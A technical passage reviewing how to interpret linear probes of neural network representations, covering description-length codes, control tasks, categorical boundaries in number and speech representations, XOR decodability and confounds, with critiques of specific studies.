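Voita and Titov applied the code to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits (kbits).

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random word labels | Code length, real tags | Code length, random word labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
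| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the embedding layer, accuracy is higher for the random labels, but their code is much longer. Their code was longer in all ten probe settings tested on that layer, while their accuracy was higher in eight. Code length also separates the two upper layers, whose order by accuracy depended on the random seed.

A second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to encode than they save. On the embedding layer, 33 and 49 units remained in the two hidden layers for real tags, and 214 and 137 for random labels. This agrees with the results from the online code.

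To compare ELMo with an untrained network, Voita and Titov kept its trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. These results come from a different dataset and probe. Each cell gives accuracy and online code length.

| Task | Embedding layer | Untrained first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 kbits | 95.7%, 294 kbits | 97.8%, 192 kbits |
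| Type of phrase | 75.9%, 1,149 kbits | 77.6%, 1,081 kbits | 86.4%, 570 kbits |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 89.9%, 60 kbits | 90.7%, 65 kbits | 92.9%, 51 kbits |

For part of speech, training raises accuracy by only 2.1 points but shortens the code by about a third. On the last task, the untrained layer has higher accuracy than the embedding layer but a longer code, so the two measures can rank representations differently.

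In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note that code length depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples as well as on the representation. To measure how much a model absorbs during training, they subtract the final model's expected loss on $n$ new examples from the online code length. They prove that this excess is zero on average for random labels drawn independently for each example, and infer that a clearly positive value requires learnable structure. But that structure may be only that words recur. In the example above, the excess is larger for the random word labels (410 bits) than for the real rule (130 bits).

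### Smooth labels have short codes

Voita and Titov's random word labels took more bits to encode than the real tags, but far fewer than a uniform code, which gives every tag the same probability. The uniform code would have needed about 5,100 kbits, 7 to 17 times as many as the random labels, depending on the layer. Labels that stay constant within a group take few bits to encode even when they are meaningless.

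The same is true of smooth block labels. In the recording of 1,000 moments with ten meaningless labels, time determines the label, so a representation that drifts has the maximum possible mutual information with the labels. Suppose Alice sends the labels with an online code, in random order and in portions that end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,000. The probe guesses that each label matches that of the nearest moment already sent. It gives this guess a probability equal to its usual success rate and divides the rest equally among the other nine labels. The first 100 labels take 332 bits and the other 900 only about 174, for a total of roughly 506, compared with 3,322 for a uniform code.

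The choice of control therefore matters as much for description length as for accuracy. Shuffling labels moment by moment would eliminate any saving in code length, while assigning new random labels to whole blocks would give a code about as short as the one for the original labels.

Alternatively, Alice can send one whole block at a time, which turns the code into a sequence of grouped splits. In the recording with 20 blocks and two categories, a probe that relies on drift would then save almost no bits, and could need more than one bit per label if it were overconfident. A probe that reads the category would save most of the bits after the first few blocks.

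Recent studies use code length with different baselines. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) followed 50 training runs of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. For seven tasks, such as part of speech and sentiment, they divided each network's variational code length by its value before training. The ratio began to improve at around step 1,000 and stabilized at about step 10,000. This baseline accounts for smoothness that an untrained network already has, but not for smoothness that develops during training.

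Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, used the online code on Chronos-Bolt, a model that forecasts time series. They fed it pure waves between 2 and 250 cycles per second and probed it for seven two-way divisions of the frequency range, such as low against high. They measured space saving, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's code length to a uniform code's. Space saving was close to 1 in all four decoder blocks, and zero or negative for random labels.

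The control shows only that the probe can't compress labels that have no structure. Pagani and colleagues cut each wave into overlapping windows and split the windows at random, checking only for exact duplicates. Shifted copies of the same wave could therefore be in both the training and the test data, always with the same real label. The control labels didn't compress at all, which suggests that each window got its own random label. Assigning one random label to each frequency would have been a stricter test.

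Their accuracy figures for single frequencies are more informative. In six of the seven tasks, accuracy dropped near the boundary between the two bands. This drop would be expected if the representation changes gradually with frequency, but not if the probe had memorised each frequency separately.

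## A category or an arbitrary cut through a continuum

Pagani and colleagues chose the frequency bands in the Chronos experiment themselves, and their probes could learn all seven divisions. Probes could probably learn similar divisions in the size of a number, the hue of a colour or the pitch of a voice. If a representation varies smoothly with a quantity, as with the band gap of crystals, a probe can learn a boundary almost anywhere along that quantity, so high accuracy is no evidence of two separate categories.

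Suppose one direction in a representation encodes a quantity $x$, which takes values evenly between 0 and 1, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A linear probe with its boundary at $c$ makes a mistake when the noise carries an example across that boundary. Unless $c$ is close to 0 or 1, the error rate is

$$2\int_0^\infty \Phi\left(-\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)du = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\,\sigma,$$

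where $u$ is the distance from the boundary and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The position $c$ has dropped out. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the probe is right 98.4 per cent of the time whether the boundary is at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.62.

Grouped splits don't detect an arbitrary cut through a continuum. They exposed the ten blocks as meaningless because nothing in the representation determined a new block's label. Here the representation encodes a real quantity, so a probe trained without values between 0.40 and 0.45 still classifies them correctly. A control task that gives each value its own random label doesn't help either, because such labels are harder to learn than any single boundary. The useful control is to train a probe on a different boundary through the same data.

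### Distances across a boundary

Psychologists test for categories in a continuum by measuring how well people can tell neighbouring stimuli apart. In categorical perception, two stimuli that differ by a fixed amount are easier to distinguish when a category boundary lies between them. *Categorical Perception* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2021) traces the idea to a 1957 study by Liberman and colleagues, who varied a synthetic speech sound in equal steps from "ba" to "da". American listeners were better at distinguishing a "ba" from a "da" than two versions of "ba" that differed by the same physical amount.

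For a network, we can replace the listener's judgement with the distance between two representations. Take a step of fixed size $\delta$ and measure

$$D(c) = \lVert h(c + \delta/2) - h(c - \delta/2) \rVert, \qquad R(b) = \frac{D(b)}{\text{average of } D(c) \text{ at other positions}}.$$

A category boundary at $b$ should give a ratio $R(b)$ clearly above 1, while an arbitrary cut should give about 1. This test requires steps that are equal on the scale the representation follows. For example, if the representation compresses large numbers logarithmically, the step from 4 to 5 is longer than the step from 19 to 20 even without a category boundary.

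This ratio is more sensitive than accuracy to a jump in the representation. If the representation in the example above makes an extra jump of 0.1 at $x = 0.5$, then with steps of 0.05 the distance across 0.5 is three times the distance across any other step. The accuracy of a probe with its boundary there rises only from 98.4 to 99.99 per cent.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also explain why learning a category should stretch the representation near its boundary. They derive a cost for a noisy code that has to identify categories, averaged over all stimuli $x$:

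$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{U(x)}{S(x)}\right].$$

The numerator measures how quickly the probability of the category changes with $x$, and the denominator measures how quickly the neural activity changes (both are Fisher information). If the probability follows a logistic curve, $U$ is about 5.5 times as large at the boundary as three curve widths away. A code's limited sensitivity is therefore best concentrated near the boundary. In networks trained to classify handwritten digits or photographs, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found larger distances near category boundaries, with a stronger effect in deeper layers.

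### One digit or two

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this test to numbers in six language models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. The candidate boundaries were 10 and 100, where written numbers gain a digit. To test the boundary at 10, Cacioli put each number from 4 to 20 into four sentences, such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", and averaged the model's activations over the sentences. This gave 17 vectors per layer, and so 136 distances between pairs of numbers.

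Cacioli compared these distances with two models. The continuous model depends only on magnitude, and the other adds a fixed boost to pairs on opposite sides of the boundary:

$$d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j|, \qquad d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j| + \mathbf{1}[\text{different digit counts}].$$

The measure of fit is the Spearman correlation, so only the ranking of the distances matters. With natural logarithms, no two numbers with the same digit count are more than 0.81 apart. The boosted model therefore ranks every pair that straddles 10 above every pair that doesn't, which is a strong prediction. In the main analysis, it still fitted better than the continuous model at every layer of all six models.

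The table gives the average gain in correlation from adding the boost. The boundary at 150 is an arbitrary cut through the numbers from 130 to 170.

| Model | At 10 | At 100 | At 150 | Hot or cold | Invented words, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 | −0.062 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 | −0.069 | 0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 | −0.038 | 0.005 |
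| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 | −0.027 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 | −0.009 | 0.017 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 | −0.039 | 0.007 |

The evidence at 100 is strong, since every gain there is several times as large as the same language model's gain at 150. The evidence at 10 is less clear. Its matched control is a cut at 15 through the numbers from 11 to 19, where the continuous model fitted better for all six language models. But the gains at 10 overlap with those at 150, and the two are nearly equal for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Cacioli suggests that the boundary at 100 may have affected the control at 150, although none of the numbers in that control is below 130.

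The gains at 10 and 100 aren't directly comparable. Around 10, the continuous model alone reached correlations of 0.60 to 0.93 at its best layers, which left little room for improvement. Around 100, its best correlations were only 0.14 to 0.44.

Distances between neighbouring numbers give clearer evidence for a boundary at 10. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average of the other steps. A purely logarithmic representation would give a ratio of 1.05, so compression can't explain the longer step. At 15, the corresponding ratios were between 0.92 and 1.07.

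#### Temperatures and invented words

Cacioli also tested whether a category in language is enough to produce a jump, using temperatures from −20 to 100°C with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C. The boost made the fit worse in all six models. Cacioli concludes that a discontinuity in how numbers are written can produce a categorical geometry, but that the words "hot" and "cold" were not enough to produce one here.

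This null result is weaker than it looks. The range includes negative numbers and a three-digit number, so changes in notation elsewhere may have hidden a small effect at 22. At a control cut of 43°C, the gains were between −0.054 and −0.065. The gain at the hot–cold boundary was higher than at the control cut in four of the six models, most clearly in Qwen (−0.009 against −0.063). The control used a narrower range of temperatures, so this difference may not mean much. Cacioli acknowledges that "hot" is a vague category and that a sharper one would be a better test.

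In another control, 17 invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket" replaced the numbers. When the prompt didn't give the order of the words, the boost had almost no effect on the fit or made it worse. When the prompt gave the order, the boost improved the fit slightly, by up to 0.017. Nothing distinguished the boundary between the sixth and seventh words from any other, so these gains are better read as the effect of an arbitrary cut, although Cacioli interprets them as a weak categorical effect. If the true distances don't follow the continuous model exactly, a boost in the middle of the range can improve the fit even when the distances don't jump there.

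#### The probe that scored 1.00

Cacioli trained a linear probe on the 17 averaged vectors from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to find a direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. The probe's accuracy was 1.00 at every layer in the main analysis. Each layer has thousands of activations, and by Cover's theorem a linear probe with that many inputs can fit any of the 131,072 ways of giving two labels to 17 points in general position. Regularisation could prevent a perfect fit to some irregular labellings, but a boundary at 8, 13 or 15 would almost certainly have scored 1.00 as well. The evidence for a category at 10 therefore comes from the distances, not the probe.

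Cacioli then added the probe's direction to the model's activations while the model decided which of two numbers was larger. The model's confidence, measured as the gap between the scores of the two answers, was normally about 8. Adding the direction at layer 5 changed this gap by 0.621, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, where the categorical geometry was much stronger, the change was only 0.018. Cacioli infers that the layer with the clearest geometry need not be the one that affects the output.

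It is less clear that the intervention changed a category. Cacioli checked the direction partly by correlating category membership with the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, and reports an average correlation of 0.83. A component that only ranked the 17 numbers by size would have a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with "below 10" and exactly the same correlation with "below 15". Moving activations along such a direction could make the model treat a number as larger or smaller, which would affect its answers to questions about size. Intervening along the direction for an arbitrary cut would test this, but the study compared its intervention only with random directions, and only in one model.

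The study also does not establish which feature of the written numbers causes the jump. Four of the six models use one more token for 10 than for 9. The two Llama models use a single token for each and still showed the jump, so it does not require a change in the number of tokens. Only Gemma and Qwen showed a boundary at or near 10 when asked how many digits a number had. In the other models, the distances changed at the boundary even though the model could not reliably name the category.

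### Continua between speech sounds

The original speech experiments used continua because natural examples mostly lie away from the boundary. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2024) used continua to test speech models in *Sylber*. They took 52 pairs of rhyming words, such as "ball" and "mall", and generated 51 versions of each pair that moved evenly from one word to the other. They then measured how similar each version's representation was to those of the two end points.

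Let $\alpha$ run from 0 at the left word to 1 at the right. If $s_L(\alpha)$ and $s_R(\alpha)$ are the two similarities, and $m_L$ and $m_R$ their lowest values along the continuum, the probability of the left word is

$$p_L(\alpha) = \frac{s_L(\alpha) - m_L}{s_L(\alpha) - m_L + s_R(\alpha) - m_R}.$$

The probability of the right word is $p_R = 1 - p_L$. The discriminability index is the average probability given to the wrong word, with the boundary $q$ placed where this is lowest:

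$$\min_q \left[\int_0^q p_R(\alpha)\,d\alpha + \int_q^1 p_L(\alpha)\,d\alpha\right].$$

If the probability switches suddenly from 1 to 0, the index is 0. If it falls in a straight line, the best boundary is in the middle and the index is $1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25$. Random discrimination gives an index of 0.5.

The index was 0.196 for a mel spectrogram, a standard description of the sound itself, and 0.141 for HuBERT, a widely used speech model. It was lowest, at 0.112, for Sylber, which Cho and colleagues trained to produce steady representations within each syllable. Sylber's training didn't use word or sound categories, so the result suggests that category boundaries can emerge without labels. The comparison with the spectrogram matters more than the comparison with 0.25, because equal steps in the simulated mouth movements may not be equal steps in sound, and even a representation that turned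 at a constant rate through a right angle would score 0.28.

The index uses the best boundary for each pair of words, so it measures how sharp a transition is, not whether it occurs where listeners hear the change. Cho and colleagues adjusted the end points so that people heard the change near the middle, but a sharp transition elsewhere could score just as well.

#### A probe that learned the tones but not the curve

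*Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) compares probes directly with human listeners. In Mandarin, the pitch of a syllable distinguishes words. The study used Tone 3, which is low and falling or dipping, and Tone 4, which falls from a high pitch. Linear probes learned to distinguish the two tones using activations from two versions of the speech model wav2vec 2.0, one trained only on unlabelled speech and the other also trained for speech recognition.

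The training data came from 36 speakers and the validation data from four others, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising voices. The probes' accuracy was 82 per cent in the early convolutional layers and up to 99 per cent in the higher layers. For a split grouped by speaker, this is strong evidence that these layers contain information about tone.

Kirby and colleagues then tested the probes on about 13,700 artificial continua, each with 14 steps from Tone 4 to Tone 3. In the experiment they were imitating, listeners' answers to isolated syllables switched from one tone to the other along an S-shaped curve. A preceding syllable shifted the curve, because listeners allowed for its effect on the pitch of the next one. Context had some of this effect on the probes, but their classifications of isolated syllables didn't follow an S-shaped curve at any layer of either model. With the second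 model, they classified most isolated syllables as Tone 4 whatever the pitch.

A learned preference alone doesn't explain this bias, because on natural speech the probes' errors went the other way. At the last layer, they mistook Tone 4 for Tone 3 four to six times as often as the reverse. The change in the data is a more likely cause. The probes were trained on syllables from whole sentences, whose representations also contain information about the surrounding words, but were tested on isolated syllables. The artificial Tone 3 also lacked the final rise that many speakers add before a pause. The experiment therefore shows that 99 per cent accuracy on natural examples is a poor guide to how a representation changes between them, but not that the models lack tone categories.

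### All groupings decodable, only some that generalise

Many labels have no natural order, so there is no continuum along which to move the boundary. The equivalent control is to regroup the experimental conditions arbitrarily and see which groupings a probe can learn. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, use two measures for this. Shattering dimensionality is a linear probe's average accuracy over all ways of dividing the conditions into two equal halves, and reflects how many two-way groupings are decodable. Cross-condition generalisation is a probe's accuracy on conditions absent from its training data.

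Take an example from *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, with a triangle and a circle that can each be red or blue. Let $s$ be 1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle, let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and suppose the representation is

$$h = (s,\; c,\; \varepsilon\,s\,c).$$

The four stimuli can be divided into two pairs in three ways. Two of these divisions are by shape and by colour. The third groups the red triangle with the blue circle, and the blue triangle with the red circle. This division is the exclusive-or (XOR) of shape and colour, and its label is the product $sc$.

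A shape probe trained only on red stimuli learns the weights $(1, 0, \varepsilon)$, up to scale. On a blue stimulus, its score is $s(1 - \varepsilon^2)$, so it is right as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1. A probe for the exclusive-or trained on the same stimuli gets the same labels, so it learns the same weights. On blue stimuli its labels are reversed, so it is always wrong. These are the accuracies in per cent, with a small amount of noise.

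| $\varepsilon$ | Shape, all stimuli | Exclusive-or, all stimuli | Shape, from red to blue | Exclusive-or, from red to blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 at best | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A colour probe trained on triangles and tested on circles gives the same results as the shape probe. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the four points are equally far apart, as large random vectors tend to be. All three groupings are decodable, but none generalises. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, all three are still decodable and the two real properties also generalise. Ordinary held-out accuracy is 100 per cent in both cases, even though only one of the representations has a consistent direction for shape.

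Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies these measures to language models. It trains each probe on three conditions from each group, tests it on the remaining two, and averages the accuracy over all 16 choices of test pair.

#### Context in the monkey brain

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had learned the correct response to four pictures in each of two contexts. The correct responses reversed between contexts, and the context changed without warning after 50 to 70 trials. Just after a picture appeared, probes could decode nearly all 35 groupings of the eight conditions in the three brain areas studied. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a probe decoded the context with about 0.9 accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation was at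 chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the picture appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 0.9 but generalisation was about 0.8, so similar accuracy came from quite different geometries.

They also report that generalisation for context was significantly lower when the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding accuracy was not. This is weaker support for the measure than it seems, because decoding accuracy fell only a little less than generalisation (by 0.053 to 0.069 in the three areas, compared with 0.065 to 0.107), and its estimates were much noisier.

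In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, generalisation developed with practice. Blue and green marked the two contexts in one set of stimuli, and pink and khaki marked them in another. Early in learning, neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to do so in the other. After learning, neurons' context preferences correlated across the sets (0.37), and a probe trained on one set could decode context in the other.

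#### A network trained on two groupings

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network on images of the digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4, so they knew which groupings mattered. In the network's second hidden layer, probes decoded all 35 groupings, including those unrelated to the task, with accuracies close to 1. Only the two trained groupings showed significant cross-condition generalisation.

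The boundary at 4 is arbitrary, but having to use it was enough to make the network represent the grouping along a consistent direction.

Generalisation alone doesn't distinguish a category from a cut through a continuum. Suppose a language model represents magnitude smoothly and in the same way whatever the numbers count. A probe for "less than 13" trained on numbers of apples will also work on numbers of cars, and so will a probe for "less than 14". Generalisation across conditions shows that they share a direction, but it takes the distance test to check whether anything changes at the boundary.

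### Probes for the exclusive-or of unrelated features

In 2024, AI safety researchers debated online whether language models contain many such arbitrary groupings. One had suggested that if a model linearly represents two features, it often also linearly represents their exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one feature is true. Another thought this absurd and ran an experiment to disprove it.

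The experiment used statements about cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States." Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for this information. The sceptic conceded the point. Results were similar in another version, where the two features were whether a text ended with "true" or "false" and whether the next word was "banana" or "shed".

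Leakage between near-copies probably doesn't explain the city result. Each statement and its negation had the same speaker, so their exclusive-or labels were opposite, and a probe that reused one's label for the other would have scored lower.

A second test used the same model with its weights shuffled. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because a given word starts from the same vector each time, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was no better than 75 per cent. A probe can reach that score by predicting true whenever either word is present, which is wrong only when both are. Training therefore seemed to make the exclusive-or decodable, not simply the large number of dimensions.

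Other participants questioned whether shuffled weights are a fair control, since a trained model's representations have to be useful for many predictions. One participant found that some small random networks also made the exclusive-or decodable when the input features were duplicated. Another tried to decode the exclusive-or of the speaker's name and the sentiment of a product review in a different model. Preliminary accuracy was at most 75 per cent, although probes for each feature alone exceeded 90 per cent. The effect may therefore depend on the features and the model.

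The simplest explanation starts from an identity. If $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, then

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab.$$

A probe that can already read $a$ and $b$ needs only one more component, which tracks whether both are true. The model might compute that component because it is useful, or it might combine many features that are each slightly correlated with it. Interference could also produce the component. If the activations for "Alice" differ slightly when "not" is also present, the difference contains the product $ab$. Or models may compute many combinations early on because it is not yet clear which ones they will need. The experiments did not settle which explanation is right.

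The explanations differ on whether the model uses the exclusive-or, but all are consistent with an exclusive-or component that is weak compared with the features themselves. In the city experiment, "not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, while their exclusive-or only became visible from about the sixth onwards. This corresponds to a small $\varepsilon$ in the coloured-shapes example.

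The size of $\varepsilon$ also matters for probes meant to detect true statements. A truth probe trained only on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, whereas it would have been at chance if $\varepsilon$ were 1. Transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was noticeably worse, so a truth probe may depend on a feature that never varied in its training data.

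## Real separation that is not of the named category

A truth probe can fail because a feature such as "not" never varied in its training data. A more common problem is that a second feature, called a confound or nuisance, varies with the label. If the negative reviews in a dataset are mostly long and the positive ones mostly short, a sentiment probe can learn length and still do well on new reviews that follow the same pattern. The probe has then found a real difference between the two groups in the representation, but that difference is length rather than sentiment.

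Confounds and smoothness produce different patterns of probe accuracy. Suppose a dataset has two equally common categories and many groups, each with a single label, and a cue matches the label in 90 per cent of examples. One probe uses only the category and another uses only the cue. A third gives each test example the label of its nearest neighbour, in a representation where only members of the same group lie close together. These are the expected accuracies in per cent.

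| The probe relies on | Random split | New groups | New groups, cue unrelated to label | New groups, cue always contradicts label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cue | 90 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Closeness | About 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If we shuffle the labels example by example and retrain, the accuracy of all three probes falls to about 50 per cent, so this test can't distinguish them. A grouped split identifies the probe that relies on closeness but not the one that relies on the cue, because the cue is also present in new groups. To detect reliance on the cue, we need examples that have either the cue or the category, but not both.

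*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a piece of reasoning was valid. Accuracy dropped to chance with random labels, which the paper presents as confirmation that the probes weren't learning spurious correlations. With the real labels, accuracy was high on held-out examples of the same kinds as in training, but at chance or below on examples that had fooled the model. A probe that had learned whether the model accepts the reasoning, rather than whether it is valid, would give the same results.

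### What the input already gives away

The simplest check for confounds is to measure how well a classifier does without the trained network. The usual text-only baseline is a linear classifier on TF-IDF features, which represent each text as a list with one number per vocabulary word. The number is how often the word occurs in the text, scaled down for words found in most texts and up for rare ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probed for unsafe requests, short character sequences made a stronger baseline than words did, so a single text baseline can understate how well the text alone predicts the category.

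A second baseline attaches the probe to the network's embedding layer, whose vectors don't depend on context. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) report both baselines alongside the usual ones in *From Encoding to Generation*. They probed Llama-3.2-3B for which of ten emotions each of 4,000 short descriptions of situations expressed.

| Classifier | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
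| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 54.5 |
| Word counts | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The layer-11 probe beats the shuffled labels by 53 points but the word counts by only 9. The average margin over word counts also hides differences between emotions. Activations beat word counts by about 9 points on "devastated" against "sad" but did slightly worse on "afraid" against "terrified".

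A text baseline improves with more labelled examples, so a small training set favours the network, which was already trained on a large amount of text. Lee and Kondor found that the AUC of word counts for toxic comments rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. For sentiment, word counts reached 0.83 and activations 0.97. They attribute this gap to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

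In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) uses probes to predict, before a model starts its answer, whether it will be right, wrong or a refusal. Kazei counts only a probe's margin over the strongest of four baselines built from the question. A model can't answer most questions about events after its training data ends, so a probe for correctness might only detect a recent year. Kazei therefore added obscure questions about earlier events. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's margin for correct answers was 3 points or less. Its margin for telling refusals from wrong answers was 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. A margin of a point or two is weak evidence here, because Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of only four baselines, which favours the probe even when the activations add nothing.

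Sometimes a classifier using only the text does nearly as well as the probe, as it did for the attributes of chatbot users. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier using word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probes on one model, so either could be detecting typical phrases of flattery.

One way to find out is to test both classifiers on texts with misleading wording. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models for three properties of a request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything in the world. A prediction counted as correct only if all three were right. The probes scored 92.5 to 94.8 per cent and the text baselines 83 to 86. The researchers then wrote requests with misleading wording. One asks about a report titled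 "Current Stock" and sounds as if it needs live data, but the request contains the answer. On these requests, the text baselines fell to 36 to 39 per cent and the probes to 58 to 62. The larger margin is good evidence that the activations contain more than the surface cues these baselines use. But the probes also lost over 30 points, so they probably relied on such cues too.

#### Untrained networks

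A third baseline is a network with random weights. It comes largely from *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018), although an earlier study of sentence vectors also used it. Zhang and Bowman probed recurrent networks for part of speech and varied the amount of labelled data used to train the probe. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the first recurrent layer for the untrained network.

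| Labelled data | Most frequent tag of each word | Untrained network | Best trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

Training the network appears to add only 3 points when the probe is trained on all the data, but it adds 20 when the probe is trained on 1 per cent. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network preserves the identity of neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough data can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name the words near a given position. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one, so the trained networks' advantage on tags must come from something other than a better record of the neighbouring words.

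A large gap in probing accuracy between a trained and an untrained network shows that training made the label easier to decode. It doesn't rule out a confound, because training can make topic, style and format easier to decode as well.

### Accuracy near its ceiling

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) followed a code-writing model, OpenCoder-1.5B, through training. For 164 Python elements, linear probes were trained to distinguish an element in its normal role, such as "for" at the start of a loop, from the same word in a comment, a string or another role. Probes with shuffled labels scored 0.50. Median accuracy on the residual stream (the vector that each layer reads and adds to) was 0.653 in the untrained network, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the last.

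This is strong evidence that training made the distinction decodable. But at every trained checkpoint tested, at least 145 of the 164 elements had an accuracy of 0.99 or more, so accuracy couldn't be used to rank the elements or tell whether the network was still changing.

The network was changing a great deal. Wilam also measured each element's profile, which lists how much every neuron's average activation differs between the two kinds of prompt, in units of that neuron's normal spread. Early in training, 1,000 steps moved the typical profile 8.56 times as far as drawing a new set of prompts did. Later in training, the ratio was 3.56.

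Near-perfect accuracy can also come from a confound. For eight elements, including "for" and "with", Wilam's two sets of prompts differed in how often certain other statements accompanied the word. The largest difference for each element ranged from 19 to 68 percentage points, although the design allowed at most 15. Matching these frequencies moved the profile for "with" 5.5 times as far as drawing new prompts did. A probe could have used the accompanying statements to tell the sets apart, and the shuffled labels would not have revealed it.

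### Reasoning types or data sources

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that language models represent different types of reasoning separately. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems of each type, taking each type from a single existing dataset. The deductive problems came from LogiQA 2.0, which tests formal logic, and the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The abductive ones came from αNLI, where the task is to choose the best explanation of two observations.

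At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified whether a problem was deductive, inductive or abductive with 100 per cent accuracy. The result was significant in a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles ($p < 0.0002$). But each type of problem came from its own dataset, so the probe could equally have learned to recognise the datasets.

αNLI problems offer two possible answers, and problems in the other datasets offer four. A classifier given only the number of options can identify every αNLI problem and guess between the other two types, so its accuracy should be 66.7 per cent. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3 per cent for such a classifier, which is hard to explain. When they left out αNLI, the probe still separated the other two types almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the only cue.

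Their main test used a regression to predict each activation vector from the data source, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction from the vector. A probe on what remained scored about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3 per cent. They conclude that the separation was "entirely" due to format.

However, this test would give about the same result for any representation. Let $r_i$ be what remains of example $i$'s vector after the subtraction. Because the regression includes the source, ordinary least squares makes the $r_i$ of each dataset average exactly zero. A probe with zero weights gives each of the three types a probability of 1/3. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights for type $k$ is then proportional to

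$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i} r_i - \sum_{i \in k} r_i = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

The loss is convex, so no other weights do better and the probe can only guess. In cross-validation, the averages of the training examples differ slightly by chance, but these differences don't help on new examples. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which leaves a small part of the original differences. Even if the network had a neuron that was active only for deduction, the data source would predict its activity perfectly and the subtraction would delete it.

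The same conclusion follows from information theory. The reasoning type never varies within one dataset, and a constant label has no mutual information with any representation. So once we know which dataset an example came from, its activations can add no information about its reasoning type.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove genuine differences. They leave it to future work to run a test that subtracts only the number of options and the response length. That test would be fairer, but it couldn't settle the question because the datasets would still differ in topic and vocabulary.

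Their other evidence is also limited. They compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types, and the closest description was the intended one in 42.5 per cent of cases. The agreement is weak, but with hundreds of problems it is clearly above the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. They also pushed the activations from one type towards another, but at least five of 20 random directions affected accuracy as much or more. This test used at most 15 problems, so it could have missed a real effect. The study shows that 100 per cent probe accuracy on these data is not evidence of separate reasoning types, but it does not show that the model lacks them.

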